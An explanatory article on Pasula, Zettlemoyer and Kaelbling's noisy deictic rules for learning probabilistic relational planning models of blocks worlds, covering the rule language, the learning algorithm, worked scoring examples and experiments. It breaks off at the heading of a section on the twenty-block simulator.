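# Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling on learning symbolic models of stochastic domains

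## What is a noisy deictic rule, and what problem does it solve?

A noisy deictic rule is a short logical description of what one action does to the objects around it, with a probability for each possible outcome. Hanna Pasula, Luke Zettlemoyer and Leslie Pack Kaelbling developed these rules at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the mid-2000s so that a robot could learn from examples how its world behaves and then use what it had learned to plan. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Planning Rules* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2004) introduced a first version for simple symbolic worlds. The first of the two main papers, *Learning Planning Rules in Noisy Stochastic Worlds* (Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling, 2005), added the features that make the rules "noisy" and "deictic". The second, *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer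 and Kaelbling, 2007), gave the full account at journal length.

### Blocks that slip and towers that fall

The robot in these papers is a simulated gripper above a table of cubes. Planning researchers have used block-stacking problems since the early 1970s, but usually in versions where every block sits squarely on the one below and nothing falls into a heap. The MIT group instead used a physics simulator in which blocks differ in size, piles are untidy and sometimes topple, and the gripper handles only medium-sized blocks, and those unreliably. Zettlemoyer and colleagues acknowledged that such worlds are "almost ridiculously simplified proxies" for jobs like unpacking an office. But in both, the same action in what looks like the same situation can have different outcomes, some of them too messy to list.

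Pasula and colleagues chose to learn a model of the world's dynamics and leave the choice of action to a planner, rather than learn a policy, which is a fixed mapping from situations to actions that does well at a single goal. They argued in 2007 that in a world this complicated, nobody could settle the right reaction to every situation in advance. They also expected a robot's control system to have several levels, with the goals at any one level changing as the robot works. In their 2004 paper, they had already complained that reinforcement learning often produces robots that can do one task and have trouble with the next. A model is useful for more than one goal. For example, knowing that tall piles fall over helps both in building a tower and in clearing the table. The robot must plan afresh for each goal, but they regarded planning as a well-studied problem.

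The model is learned rather than written by an engineer because people are bad at writing such models, especially at getting the numbers right.

All of this assumes that the robot sees the complete and correct state of the world at every moment. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling called this assumption "very strong, and ultimately indefensible", and made removing it a high priority for future work.

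### States, actions and rules

A predicate names a property or a relation, such as *on(X, Y)*, and a literal is a predicate with its arguments, asserted or denied. A state is a full list of which literals hold at one moment. Take two blocks, c1 and c2, stacked on a table t, with nothing in the gripper:

```
on(c1, c2), on(c2, t), inhand-nil, clear(c1), table(t)
```

Here *inhand-nil* means that the gripper is empty, and *clear* means that nothing sits on the block. Every literal missing from the list is false. The 2007 article's version of this scene also records which objects are blocks and how high each one stands, and it has 25 parts when written out with all its negative literals. The names c1 and c2 are arbitrary tags from the perceptual system, so the robot gains nothing useful by learning about c1 in particular. It needs variables to learn about any block that sits on something.

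A planning rule, or operator, supplies them. Here is one for picking up block X from object Y, with chance left out for now:

```
pickup(X, Y) :  on(X, Y), inhand-nil
    →  ¬on(X, Y), inhand(X), ¬inhand-nil, clear(Y)
```

The context follows the colon and gives the conditions under which the rule applies. The outcome, after the arrow, is a set of changes that happen together. Suppose the robot tries *pickup(c1, c2)* in the state above. Matching the action sets X to c1 and Y to c2, so the context becomes *on(c1, c2), inhand-nil*. Both literals hold, so the rule covers this state and action. The next state contains *inhand(c1)* and *clear(c2)*, and no longer contains *on(c1, c2)* or *inhand-nil*.

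The rule does not mention *on(c2, t)*, *clear(c1)* or *table(t)*, so under the frame assumption they carry over unchanged. Without this assumption, every rule would have to mention every object that the action does not affect.

In 2004, Pasula and colleagues listed three assumptions built into their language. The first was the frame assumption, the second was that effects depend on what objects are like rather than which objects they are, and the third was that each action has only a few distinct outcomes. Such assumptions help a learner because a language that can describe worlds the robot will never meet only gives it more ways to overfit its experience. But a falling tower violates the first and third, and Pasula and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper that these two might be too rigid for real problems.

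### Adding probabilities

The starting point for the 2005 and 2007 papers was the probabilistic STRIPS rule, which the authors credit to Avrim Blum and John Langford's work of 1999. STRIPS is the classic planning formalism of 1971, and the probabilistic variety is a little older than that credit suggests: *Probabilistic Effects*, part of a description of the planning language PPDDL, attributes it to Kushmerick and colleagues in 1995. The change to the rule above is simple. It now has several outcomes, whose probabilities sum to one:

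```
pickup(X, Y) :  inhand-nil, on(X, Y)
    → lifted   .80 : inhand(X), clear(Y), ¬on(X, Y), ¬inhand-nil
      dropped  .10 : clear(Y), on(X, t), ¬on(X, Y)
      neither  .10 : no change
```

Four times in five the gripper lifts the block. One time in ten the block drops onto the table, and one time in ten nothing happens. Each outcome, with the frame assumption filling in the rest, produces exactly one next state. To find the probability that rule *r* gives to a move from state *s* to state *s′* under action *a*, one adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that lead there:

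$$P(s' \mid s, a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(s' \mid \Psi'_i, s, a, r)\, p_i$$

Here $\Psi'_i$ is the *i*-th outcome and $p_i$ is its probability. The other factor is 1 if that outcome turns *s* into *s′* and 0 otherwise.

Usually only one term is nonzero, but outcomes can overlap. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling give the example of a rule for painting a block, which leaves the block painted and the gripper wet with probability .8 and changes nothing with probability .2. If the block is already painted and the gripper is already wet, both outcomes lead to the same state, and that state gets probability 1. The overlap matters later because someone observing such a transition cannot tell which outcome produced it.

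A set of rules describes a world as long as at most one rule covers any given state and action. In this basic version, if no rule covers a state and action, the prediction is that nothing changes.

### Deictic references

In *pickup(X, Y)*, the robot really chooses only X. Once it has decided to lift c1, Y has to be whatever is under c1, and the condition *on(X, Y)* is in the context only to identify that object. Y is an argument because older planning languages require an action to name every object it might change. This is wasteful. With twenty blocks and a table, there are 400 ways to fill in *pickup(X, Y)*, but if each block sits on only one thing, at most twenty of them pair a block with what it sits on. Many planners would generate all 400 and discard most of them.

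Zettlemoyer and colleagues cut the action down to the one object the robot does choose, and let the rule find the others:

```
pickup(X) :  { Y : on(X, Y),  T : table(T) }
    inhand-nil
    → lifted   .80 : inhand(X), clear(Y), ¬on(X, Y), ¬inhand-nil
      dropped  .10 : clear(Y), on(X, T), ¬on(X, Y)
      neither  .10 : no change
```

The entries in braces are deictic references, variables that pick out an object by its relation to the action. Y is "the thing X is on" and T is "the table". The action supplies X, and the procedure then binds the references in order. It looks for objects that satisfy *on(X, Y)* and, if it finds exactly one, binds Y to that object. Then it does the same for T. A later reference can build on an earlier one. For example, to denote the red block on the table, a rule first binds V1 to the table and then V2 to the red block on V1.

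If a reference picks out no object, or more than one, the rule does not apply. This keeps the coverage test fast because there are never alternative bindings to search. But it also means that a rule referring to "the block underneath" cannot apply when a block rests on two others.

Suppose c1 bridges c2 and c3. Both *on(c1, c2)* and *on(c1, c3)* hold, so *on(X, Y)* has two answers and the rule fails to cover an ordinary attempt to lift c1. The older two-argument rule would have applied, but its prediction would have been wrong, because it deletes *on(c1, c2)* while the frame assumption preserves *on(c1, c3)*, leaving the block in the gripper and still resting on c3. Making no prediction is arguably better. Still, it is a little odd that the 2007 article motivates deictic reference with blocks that sit on several others. A rule can handle two supports only if it has a separate reference for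 each, and the language must provide something to tell them apart, such as size or colour.

Linguists call expressions like "this" and "here" deictic because their reference depends on the speaker's situation. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling trace their use of the term to *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987), which describes a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at hostile bees. A conventional program would have labelled the bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and tracked each one. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) explains that Pengi registered only things like *the-bee-I-am-attacking*, so it could do the same things about any bee in that role.

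Agre wanted deictic references so that he could do without variables, plans and world models. Pengi's central system consisted only of logic gates and wires, with no memory. The MIT rules use his insight about reference but not the rest of his programme, since their deictic references are variables in a world model used for planning.

The link between the two is Benson's 1996 Stanford thesis, *Learning Action Models for Reactive Autonomous Agents*, about a learning agent named TRAIL. Benson's "indexical-functional variables" had names like *Location-of-Robot*, and each could take at most one value in a situation. With them, TRAIL could express, for example, that a photocopying action works only if the copier is at the robot's location, wherever that is. Benson got the single value from predicates that behave like functions, as an object's location does, and the domain's designer declared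 which argument was the output. A deictic reference in the MIT rules only has to be unique in the current state, so Pasula and colleagues called their version a generalisation of his. Zettlemoyer and colleagues thought Benson's system came closest to what they needed but could not handle effects as complex as a falling pile.

### Noise

When a tall stack topples, the blocks can land in an enormous number of ways. It would be false to give these results probability zero, and hopeless to write an outcome for each. So the authors added one more outcome to every rule, with a probability and no description:

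```
pickup(X) :  { Y : on(X, Y),  T : table(T) }
    inhand-nil
    → lifted   .80 : inhand(X), clear(Y), ¬on(X, Y), ¬inhand-nil
      dropped  .10 : clear(Y), on(X, T), ¬on(X, Y)
      neither  .05 : no change
      other    .05 : noise
```

One time in twenty, something else happens. With this addition the rule is a noisy deictic rule, or NDR.

The formula for next states now has a gap, because there is no distribution over what follows when noise occurs. The authors fill it with a small constant, $p_{\min}$, as a floor under the probability of any particular state given noise:

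$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a, r) = p_{\text{noise}}\, p_{\min} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(s' \mid \Psi'_i, s, a, r)\, p_i$$

The 2005 experiments set $p_{\min}$ to 0.00001. Suppose the gripper reaches for a block, the tower collapses, and the blocks land in an arrangement that none of the listed outcomes produces. Every term in the sum is then zero, which leaves a probability of 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005, or one in two million. If the gripper lifts the block cleanly, the same formula gives 0.8000005. The rule therefore allows unmodelled events but gives them very low probability. Training a learner to assign high probability to the examples it has seen thus encourages it to find explicit outcomes for them where it can.

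The result is a partial model. A planner can use it to predict that an action will go wrong in some unlisted way 5 per cent of the time, but not to predict where the blocks will be afterwards, or whether that would help or hurt. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling considered replacing the constant with a proper distribution, which would have had to exclude impossible worlds, such as those with blocks floating in mid-air. They judged it reasonable to leave the unlisted outcomes unmodelled as long as they are too unlikely to plan for.

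Pasula and colleagues noted that $p_{\min}$ may exceed the true minimum probability, so it is not strictly the lower bound that the formula suggests. They added that $p_{\min}$ times the number of possible states should not exceed 1 for the model to be well defined. The value in the 2005 paper therefore allows at most 100,000 states. But that paper's experiments used twenty blocks, and twenty distinct blocks can form ten two-block towers in about 670 billion ways, so the bound cannot hold for all of those states at once. $p_{\min}$ is better understood as a fixed penalty for each event the model leaves unexplained.

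A default rule applies when no other rule covers a situation, as may happen with the block that bridges two others. It also applies when two or more specific rules cover the same situation, since their predictions may conflict. Its context is empty, and it has two outcomes, no change and noise. In one of the 2007 examples, no change has probability .6 and noise has .4, which amounts to a background rate of surprise. Without the noise outcome, the rule would always predict that nothing changes.

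### Concepts built from "on"

The running rule is still flawed because its context doesn't require X to be clear. If the robot is asked to pick up c2, the lower block of the original pair, the rule predicts that c2 will probably end up in the gripper, presumably with c1 still on top of it. In the simulator, however, the gripper comes down from above and most likely grasps c1. To predict that, a rule must be able to refer to "the block at the top of the stack that contains X", which neither *on* nor *clear* can do alone.

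The third extension is a small language for defining new predicates and functions, which the papers name concepts, out of the ones the robot observes. It has "and", "there exists", "for all", counting (written #) and transitive closure (written with a star), which follows a relation through a chain of any length. Given only *on* and the labels *block* and *table*, the 2007 article defines the rest of the usual blocks-world vocabulary, and some that is not usual:

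```
above(X, Y)    :=  on*(X, Y)
height(X)      :=  #Y. above(X, Y)
inhand(X)      :=  block(X) ∧ ¬∃Y. on(X, Y)
clear(X)       :=  ¬∃Y. on(Y, X)
inhand-nil     :=  ¬∃Y. inhand(Y)
topstack(X, Y) :=  clear(X) ∧ above(X, Y)
```

So a block is in the hand if it rests on nothing. X is above Y if a chain of *on* links leads down from X to Y, and X is the top of Y's stack if it is above Y and clear. The height of X is the number of things below it. (The 2005 definition of *inhand* leaves out the *block(X)* test. Read literally, that would make the table count as held, since a table rests on nothing either, and the gripper could never be empty.)

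With these in hand, both papers give a rule for the robot that reaches for a buried block:

```
pickup(X) :  { T : table(T),  Y : topstack(Y, X),  Z : on(Y, Z) }
    height(Y) < 9, inhand-nil
    → lifted   .80 : ¬on(Y, Z)
      dropped  .10 : on(Y, T), ¬on(Y, Z)
      neither  .05 : no change
      other    .05 : noise
```

In a tower with c1 on c2 on c3, the rule for *pickup(c3)* binds Y to c1, the top block, and Z to c2, the block under it. The height of c1 is three, so the context holds. The most likely outcome is that c1 comes off c2. The block named in the action, c3, does not appear in any outcome.

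The outcomes are also much shorter now. The first one used to specify that the block is in the hand, that the hand is no longer empty and that the block below is clear. Now it is the single literal *¬on(Y, Z)*, because those facts all follow from it by definition. Concepts appear in contexts and deictic references but never in outcomes, because the robot can compute every concept from the primitive literals of the next state.

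Predicting concepts directly would also be hard. If the gripper lifts the top block off a tower of ten, only one *on* literal becomes false, but ten *above* literals also become false and the block's height drops from ten to zero. A rule that predicted all these changes would need a different list of them for each tower height.

Planning languages already allowed derived predicates of this kind, but a human had to supply them. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling thought hand-engineering a vocabulary for each new problem was slow and error-prone, so they had the learner invent its concepts along with its rules.

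## How are the rules learned from examples?

The training data are triples (*s*, *a*, *s′*), each giving the state before an action, the action, and the state that followed. The learner gets the whole batch at once and does not choose which actions the robot tries. It has to work out how many rules there should be, when each rule applies, what outcomes it has, and how likely each outcome is.

Pasula and colleagues judged every candidate rule set *R* by a single score:

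$$S(R) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in E} \log \hat P(s' \mid s, a, r_{(s,a)}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{PEN}(r)$$

The first sum adds up the log probabilities that the rules give to what happened in each example in the set *E*. Here $r_{(s,a)}$ is the rule that governs the example, and $\hat P$ uses the small constant $p_{\min}$ for noise. The second sum penalizes complexity. PEN(*r*) is the number of literals in a rule's context, references and outcomes, and α is the weight on each literal. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling chose this penalty because it was simple and no alternative they tried informally did better. They set α to 1.0 in 2005 and 0.5 in 2007.

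Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing very steeply with the size of the problem. Even choosing the outcomes of a single rule is NP-hard. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling argued this in *Learning Probabilistic Planning Rules*, an early draft of the work, by translating a problem already known to be hard, that of finding the fewest subsets from a given collection that together contain every element of a set. Each element becomes a training example, and each subset becomes a possible outcome that accounts for the examples in it. The smallest set of outcomes that explains all the data then gives the solution to the original problem.

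The authors settled for greedy search, which takes whichever available step improves the score most and stops when no step improves it. They nested three searches. LearnRules looks for a set of rules and calls InduceOutcomes whenever it needs a rule's outcomes. InduceOutcomes calls LearnParameters for the probabilities. *GLIB* (2020), a later paper on how such learners should explore, abbreviates the method to LNDR, for "Learning NDRs".

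### Setting the probabilities

LearnParameters starts with a rule that lacks only its probabilities. The rule's number of literals is already fixed, so the algorithm only has to maximize the likelihood of the data. If exactly one outcome accounts for each example, an outcome's probability is the fraction of examples it accounts for, so an outcome that accounts for eight examples out of ten gets probability .8.

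Counting fails when outcomes overlap, as they do when the robot paints a block that is already painted. The noise outcome overlaps with every other outcome because it gives some probability to every next state. No general formula gives the best probabilities in these cases, but the log likelihood is a concave function of them, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling used the conditional gradient method to find it. Each iteration shifts probability towards the outcome that would raise the likelihood fastest, and the method stops when the improvement drops below 10⁻⁶. This search, LearnParameters, is the only one of the three that is sure to find the best answer. When the noise outcome is the only one that overlaps with others, the result is almost exactly what counting would give, because $p_{\min}$ is so small.

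### Finding the outcomes

InduceOutcomes starts with an action, a context and any deictic references. For each example that fits them, it records the literals that changed, and every distinct set of changes becomes an initial outcome. It can then combine two compatible outcomes into a new one, or delete an outcome if others account for all of its examples. After each of these steps, it calls LearnParameters again and removes any outcome whose probability is zero.

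The authors illustrated this with two coins and an action, *flip-coupled*, that turns both to heads half the time and both to tails otherwise. Suppose the learner sees four flips, where *h* means heads and *t* tails:

```
1.  t(c1), h(c2)  →  h(c1), h(c2)     changes: h(c1)
2.  h(c1), t(c2)  →  h(c1), h(c2)     changes: h(c2)
3.  h(c1), h(c2)  →  t(c1), t(c2)     changes: t(c1), t(c2)
4.  h(c1), h(c2)  →  h(c1), h(c2)     changes: none
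```

This gives four initial outcomes for an action that really has two. The outcomes also overlap. Example 4 fits *h(c1)* and *h(c2)* as well as "no change", because turning a coin to heads does nothing if it already shows heads. Ignoring noise, the best probabilities are .375 each for *h(c1)* and *h(c2)*, .25 for two tails and zero for "no change", even though nothing changed in one of the four examples.

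The search then combines *h(c1)* and *h(c2)* into one outcome, both heads, which accounts for examples 1, 2 and 4. (The 2007 article lists examples 1, 2 and 3, but example 3 ends in two tails.) This makes the narrower outcomes redundant, leaving both heads with probability .75 and both tails with .25, which is as close to the true even split as these four examples allow. With α at 0.5 and base-10 logarithms, the score rises from −3.58 to −2.98. Both sets of outcomes contain four literals, so the whole gain comes from the likelihood.

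In 2004, Pasula and colleagues tested an earlier version of this search on 300 random examples at a time. With six coupled coins, it reduced an average of 69.75 initial outcomes to the correct two. It did much worse when each coin flipped independently, because the number of outcomes then doubles with each added coin, which breaks the assumption that an action has few distinct outcomes. With four independent coins it ended with an average of 20 outcomes when 16 were enough, and with five or six it did not finish in a reasonable time.

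When a rule has variables, InduceOutcomes replaces object names with them wherever it can. If an object that no variable refers to changes, a rule without constants cannot describe the change, so the example has to count as noise.

### Searching for rules

LearnRules begins with only the default rule, so at first it treats every change in the data as noise. At each step, it applies a set of operators to generate altered rule sets, then moves to the one with the highest score.

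The 2004 algorithm worked in the opposite direction. It began with a separate rule for every combination of state and action in the data, with the entire state as the rule's context, and then tried to generalise. It could drop a literal from a context or replace a constant with a variable, and two other operators reversed these changes. Its penalty counted the literals in a rule's context and the rule's outcomes. The algorithm had no noise outcome, so every rule had to account for every example it covered.

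Starting from specific rules keeps the search close to the data, but it takes a lot of computation when a few simple rules would describe a large data set. In a world with twenty blocks and a table, the relation *on* alone contributes 441 literals to each state. The noise outcome made it possible to start from the default rule instead, since that rule can cover every example the learner has yet to explain. The authors said they chose this starting point because it was simple and worked well in informal experiments.

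The main operator for turning noise into rules is ExplainExamples, which builds a rule around each example that the default rule currently handles. Suppose the robot lifts block b off block a, which sits on the table. The operator first replaces b with a variable X and fills the context with every literal about X that was true beforehand. Block a also changed, because b is no longer on it, so the operator creates a deictic reference Y for a and fills that with true literals too. InduceOutcomes supplies the outcomes. In the paper's illustration, the gripper lifts the block nine times in ten and drops it onto the table once. The drop counts as noise because the rule has no variable for the table.

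This first draft has eighteen conditions, including such useless ones as *¬on(X, X)*. The operator then deletes literals greedily for as long as the score improves, and four remain:

```
pickup(X) :  { Y : on(X, Y) }
    inhand-nil, clear(X), height(X) = 2
    → .90 : ¬on(X, Y)
      .10 : noise
```

The learning algorithm could then drop *height(X) = 2*, so that the rule applies to towers of any height. But if taller towers behave differently, the rule's probabilities will fit every case less well, and the loss in likelihood can easily outweigh the benefit of having one fewer literal.

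Finally, the operator adds the rule to a copy of the current rule set and deletes any old rule that covers one of the same training examples. If that leaves some examples without a rule, they go back to the default rule. This keeps the rules from overlapping on the training data. Most of the other operators add their new rules in the same way:

| Purpose | Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
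| Remove | DropRules | Deletes a whole rule |
| Remove | DropLits | Deletes a literal from a context |
| Remove | DropRefs | Deletes a deictic reference |
| Add | AddLits | Adds a literal to a context or reference |
| Add | AddRefs | Adds a deictic reference |
| Add | SplitOnLits | Replaces a rule with several, one for each value of a literal |
| Adjust numbers | ChangeRanges | Replaces one number with another, such as *height(X) = 2* with *height(X) = 1* |
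| Adjust numbers | GeneralizeEquality | Loosens "=" to "≤" or "≥" |
| Handle constants | RaiseConstants | Replaces a named object with a variable |
| Handle constants | SplitVariables | Replaces a variable with named objects, one rule for each |

With ExplainExamples, that makes eleven operators in 2007. Zettlemoyer and colleagues had eight in 2005, without GeneralizeEquality and the two that handle constants.

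ExplainExamples already trims literals from a rule, but it compares the trimmed rule only with the default rule, as a quick way to find a sensible size. DropLits is still useful because it tests the same deletion against the full rule set, where the more general rule may replace others.

### Three attempts to put down a block

The 2007 article works through a small case with blocks B0, B1 and B2. In each example the robot is holding B2 and tries to put it on B1.

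1. B0 is on top of B1, and B2 lands on B0.
2. The start is the same, but B2 falls to the table.
3. B1 is clear, and B2 lands on it.

ExplainExamples might propose one rule for each:

```
Rule A (from example 1)
puton(X) :  { Y : inhand(Y),  Z : on(Z, X) }
    → .50 : on(Y, Z)
      .50 : noise

Rule B (from example 2)
puton(X) :  { Y : inhand(Y),  T : table(T) }
    → .33 : on(Y, T)
      .33 : on(Y, X)
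      .34 : noise

Rule C (from example 3)
puton(X) :  { Y : inhand(Y) }
    clear(X)
    → 1.0 : on(Y, X)
```

Rule A covers examples 1 and 2, which start from the same state. It has no variable for the table, so it can only account for the fall in example 2 as noise. Rule B covers all three examples and fails to explain only the outcome of example 1, because it cannot refer to B0. Rule C covers only example 3 and predicts its outcome with certainty.

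The scores below use α = 0.5 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.0000001. The article does not state the base of its logarithms, but its figures require base 10. Rule B's probabilities are exact thirds here.

| Rule set (each with the default rule) | Log probability of example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Literals | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule only | −7 | −7 | −7 | 0 | 0 | −21 |
| Rule A | −0.301 | −7.301 | −7 | 3 | 1.5 | −16.102 |
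| Rule B | −7.477 | −0.477 | −0.477 | 4 | 2 | −10.431 |
| Rule C | −7 | −7 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −15.5 |
| Rule B with a reference to the block on X | −0.301 | −0.301 | −7 | 5 | 2.5 | −10.102 |
| The same, plus rule C | −0.301 | −0.301 | 0 | 8 | 4 | −4.602 |

Two of these scores differ slightly from the printed ones. The article gives −16.101 for rule A, which is an error in the last digit, and −10.443 for rule B. The second figure results from giving all three outcomes of rule B, including noise, a probability of .33, as Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Pack Kaelbling did in an earlier manuscript. Neither difference changes the order of the moves.

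The search picks rule B, which now covers every example. ExplainExamples has nothing left to explain, so the only way forward is to alter the rule. AddRefs adds *Z : on(Z, X)*, a reference to the block on top of X:

```
puton(X) :  { Y : inhand(Y),  T : table(T),  Z : on(Z, X) }
    → .50 : on(Y, Z)
      .50 : on(Y, T)
```

The rule can now describe where B2 landed in example 1. But it no longer applies to example 3, where nothing is on B1, so the default rule treats that example as noise. The change raises the combined probability of the examples enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra literal. According to the article, it raises the probabilities of all the examples, but the probability of example 3 drops from one in three to one in ten million. In base-10 log probability, example 1 gains 7.176, example 2 gains 0.176 and example 3 loses 6.523. The net gain is 0.829, and the penalty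 is 0.5.

With example 3 back under the default rule, ExplainExamples can propose rule C again, and this time the two rules do not overlap. Adding rule C one step earlier would have displaced rule B and left the score at −15.5. The search stops at a score of −4.602. The penalty for literals accounts for 4 of this, and the rest comes from real uncertainty about where B2 lands when B1 is covered. The finished rules apply only to a block directly on X. The authors noted that the learner would need examples with taller stacks to learn about whatever is at the top of one.

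At these settings, an example's log probability rises from −7 to 0 if it goes from being noise with probability 1 to being predicted with probability 1. Each literal carries a penalty of 0.5, so that gain would offset 14 literals. The allowance is this generous because $p_{\min}$ is very low. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling counted only 25 possible states in this world and said they kept the low value for consistency with their later experiments. If $p_{\min}$ were 1/25, the default rule alone would score −4.19, and none of rules A, B and C would improve on it.

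The penalty on literals matters just as much. At the 2005 value of α, 1.0, the penalty for the new reference would exceed the 0.829 it gains. The search would therefore stop at rule B with a score of −12.431, although the finished pair of rules would score −8.602.

### Inventing concepts

So far the learner has had a fixed vocabulary. LearnConcepts extends it by trial and error. It builds candidate concepts by applying the operations of the concept language, such as counting, to the literals it already has. It then runs LearnRules with the enlarged vocabulary and checks which candidates appear in the learned rules. The next round builds new candidates from the literals in those rules. LearnConcepts discards any candidate that it has already tried or that is always true or always false in the data. It stops when a round produces no new concept that the rules use.

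"Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains" shows how the learner could define *topstack* in two rounds. In the first, it defines *above(X, Y)* by following a chain of *on* relations. If the learned rules use *above*, the second round can combine it with *clear(X)* to complete the definition. If *clear* is not among the observed predicates, the learner has to discover it first as well. Because the learner can build only on concepts that the rules already use, it would drop a concept after one round if that concept were useful only for defining others.

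As an example in the earlier manuscript, Pasula and colleagues defined *inhand-nil*, which means the gripper is empty, as "everything is on something". That is always false because the table is never on anything, so LearnConcepts would have discarded it. The published list of concept-building operators also seems to be incomplete. None of them turns *above(X, Y)* into *height(X)*, although Pasula and colleagues report that the learner found *height(X)*.

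A language this rich makes it easy to overfit, for instance with a concept that is true of exactly one training example. The authors therefore charge for each distinct concept that a rule set uses:

$$S'(R) = S(R) - \alpha'\, c(R)$$

Here *c(R)* is the number of concepts and α′ is the penalty for each. The 2005 paper set α′ to 5.0 and $p_{\min}$ to 0.00001. If its logarithms were also base 10, the penalty for one concept exactly equalled the gain in score from explaining one noise example with certainty, before subtracting any penalty for literals.

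### Local optima, overlaps and running time

The operators can in principle build any rule set from the default rule, but a search guided by the score is not guaranteed to find the best one. Lang and Toussaint, who built planners for these rules, write in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) that no one can give guarantees about the learner's behaviour because it relies on greedy heuristics.

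LearnRules prevents its rules from overlapping on the training examples, but two of them may still cover the same new situation, in which case the default rule applies. Pasula and colleagues did not consider this serious, since such cases can be added to the next training set and should be rare with enough data. Lang and Toussaint were more concerned. In their planners, applying the default rule means not knowing what an action will do, and doing nothing is always better than taking such an action. The planner can therefore ignore any action without a unique covering rule, so an action that two accurate rules both cover is as useless to it as one the robot has never tried. They recommended biasing the learner towards rules with mutually exclusive contexts.

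ExplainExamples proposes one new rule set for every example that the default rule handles, which is initially the whole training set. That number falls quickly because the operator is biased toward rules that cover many examples. The other operators propose more rule sets as the number of rules grows, but the complexity penalty keeps the number of rules small. In the 2007 experiments, LearnRules never took more than 50 steps and LearnConcepts never needed more than five rounds. The entire algorithm never ran for more than six hours on a single processor, after the authors had put considerable effort into storing intermediate results. They also reported informally that learning noisy deictic rules took minutes on a standard desktop computer, while learning traditional rules could take hours. They expected the approach to require too much computation to be practical in more complex domains,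 and planned to replace it with algorithms that learn as the examples arrive.

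## What did the experiments show?

In 2004 and again in 2007, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling tested the learner on examples from worlds whose rules they had written themselves, so they could compare the learned probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knew the true rules in the physics simulator, so there they judged the learned rules by how well a planner could use them.

### Worlds with known rules

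The team wrote two such worlds. In the slippery gripper world, a robot arm moves blocks and a nozzle paints them. Painting sometimes wets the gripper, which then fails more often until the robot dries it. In the 2007 version, a dry gripper lifts one block off another with probability 0.7, and a wet gripper does so with probability 0.33. The trucks and drivers world comes from a 2002 planning competition. Its drivers can drive trucks between locations or walk.

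The measure of error was the average variational distance:

$$VD(P, \hat P) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \left| P(e) - \hat P(e) \right|$$

For each test example *e*, *P(e)* and $\hat P(e)$ are the probabilities that the true rules and the learned rules assign to what happened. If the gripper lifts a block, and the true and learned probabilities of that are .7 and .6, the example adds the difference, .1, to the sum. A perfect model scores 0. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling chose this measure partly because it still works when a learned rule assigns probability zero to something that happens, whereas a log likelihood would become infinite.

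The scores make the models look a little better than they are. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling generated the data so that the action had a chance to change something in only about half the examples. Nothing happens in the other half, which even an empty rule set predicts correctly. A distance of .1 can therefore mean an average error of .2 on the examples where the action could change something.

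In 2004, Pasula and colleagues first compared their rules with dynamic Bayesian networks, a standard kind of model that links each fact about the next state to the facts it depends on. The rules in this test were propositional, meaning they had no variables, so a rule about block b0 applied only to b0. They did better than the networks on all four actions tested: *paint*, *pickup*, *drive* and *walk*. But with four blocks, the network learner kept getting stuck in local optima and never found a satisfactory model. In an easier world with two blocks, its error fell below .07 in seven of ten trials, and in one trial it generalised better than the rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence about one search algorithm than about what Bayesian networks can represent.

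Relational rules, which use variables, beat propositional ones, and the gap grew with the number of arguments an action takes. A rule about any block can be learned from examples of every block, rather than only from examples of a particular block such as b0. Relational rules were also quicker to find. In their 2003 draft, Pasula and colleagues reported that in worlds with eight blocks, the search took about 7,000 steps to converge on propositional rules and about 300 with variables.

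Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling also trained relational rules for *paint* and *pickup* in a world with four blocks and tested them in worlds with up to twenty. The error did not really increase. Generalizing to larger worlds is one of the main attractions of relational rules, but here the same few rules describe an action however many blocks there are, so a learner that finds them must do equally well at any size. They reported no such test in the physics simulator, where a bigger world could have taller and less stable piles.

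Pasula and colleagues wrote that the results "should not be surprising", since they had designed the rules for worlds like these, and that it would have been a serious problem if more general methods had done better.

In the coin tests, InduceOutcomes found the two outcomes of coupled coins but failed on coins that flip independently, which do not fit its representation. An intermediate action picks one coin at random and flips it, which requires two outcomes per coin. For this action, the number of outcomes the search found was on average within 0.25 of the correct number for two to six coins.

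### Deictic rules and the lost pedestrian

In 2007, Pasula and colleagues repeated the comparison with three versions of the newer algorithm. The propositional version had constants but no variables, the relational version had both, and the deictic version had variables and deictic references but no constants. They averaged results over ten trials for each training set size and tested on 400 examples. Deictic rules had the lowest error on *paint*, *pickup* and *drive*, but not on *walk*.

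A driver who sets out on foot usually arrives, but one time in ten ends up somewhere random:

```
walk(D, From, To) :  at(D, From), path(From, To)
    → .9 : at(D, To), ¬at(D, From)
      .1 : at(D, L), ¬at(D, From),  for a random L with path(From, L)
```

The deictic language cannot express the last line. A reference has to pick out exactly one object, and *L : path(From, L)* picks out several whenever the driver could get lost in more than one place. With constants, a learner can write a separate rule for each starting point and list every place the driver might end up, but this takes more data. The deictic learner quickly found the best rules it could express, and the other two learners eventually overtook it. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling suggested allowing quantifiers in outcomes so that one rule could describe *walk*.

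Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling attribute the deictic learner's success on the other actions to the ban on constants, which they say kept it from overfitting. That is plausible, but the relational version has constants and also lacks deictic references, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Twenty blocks and a gripper

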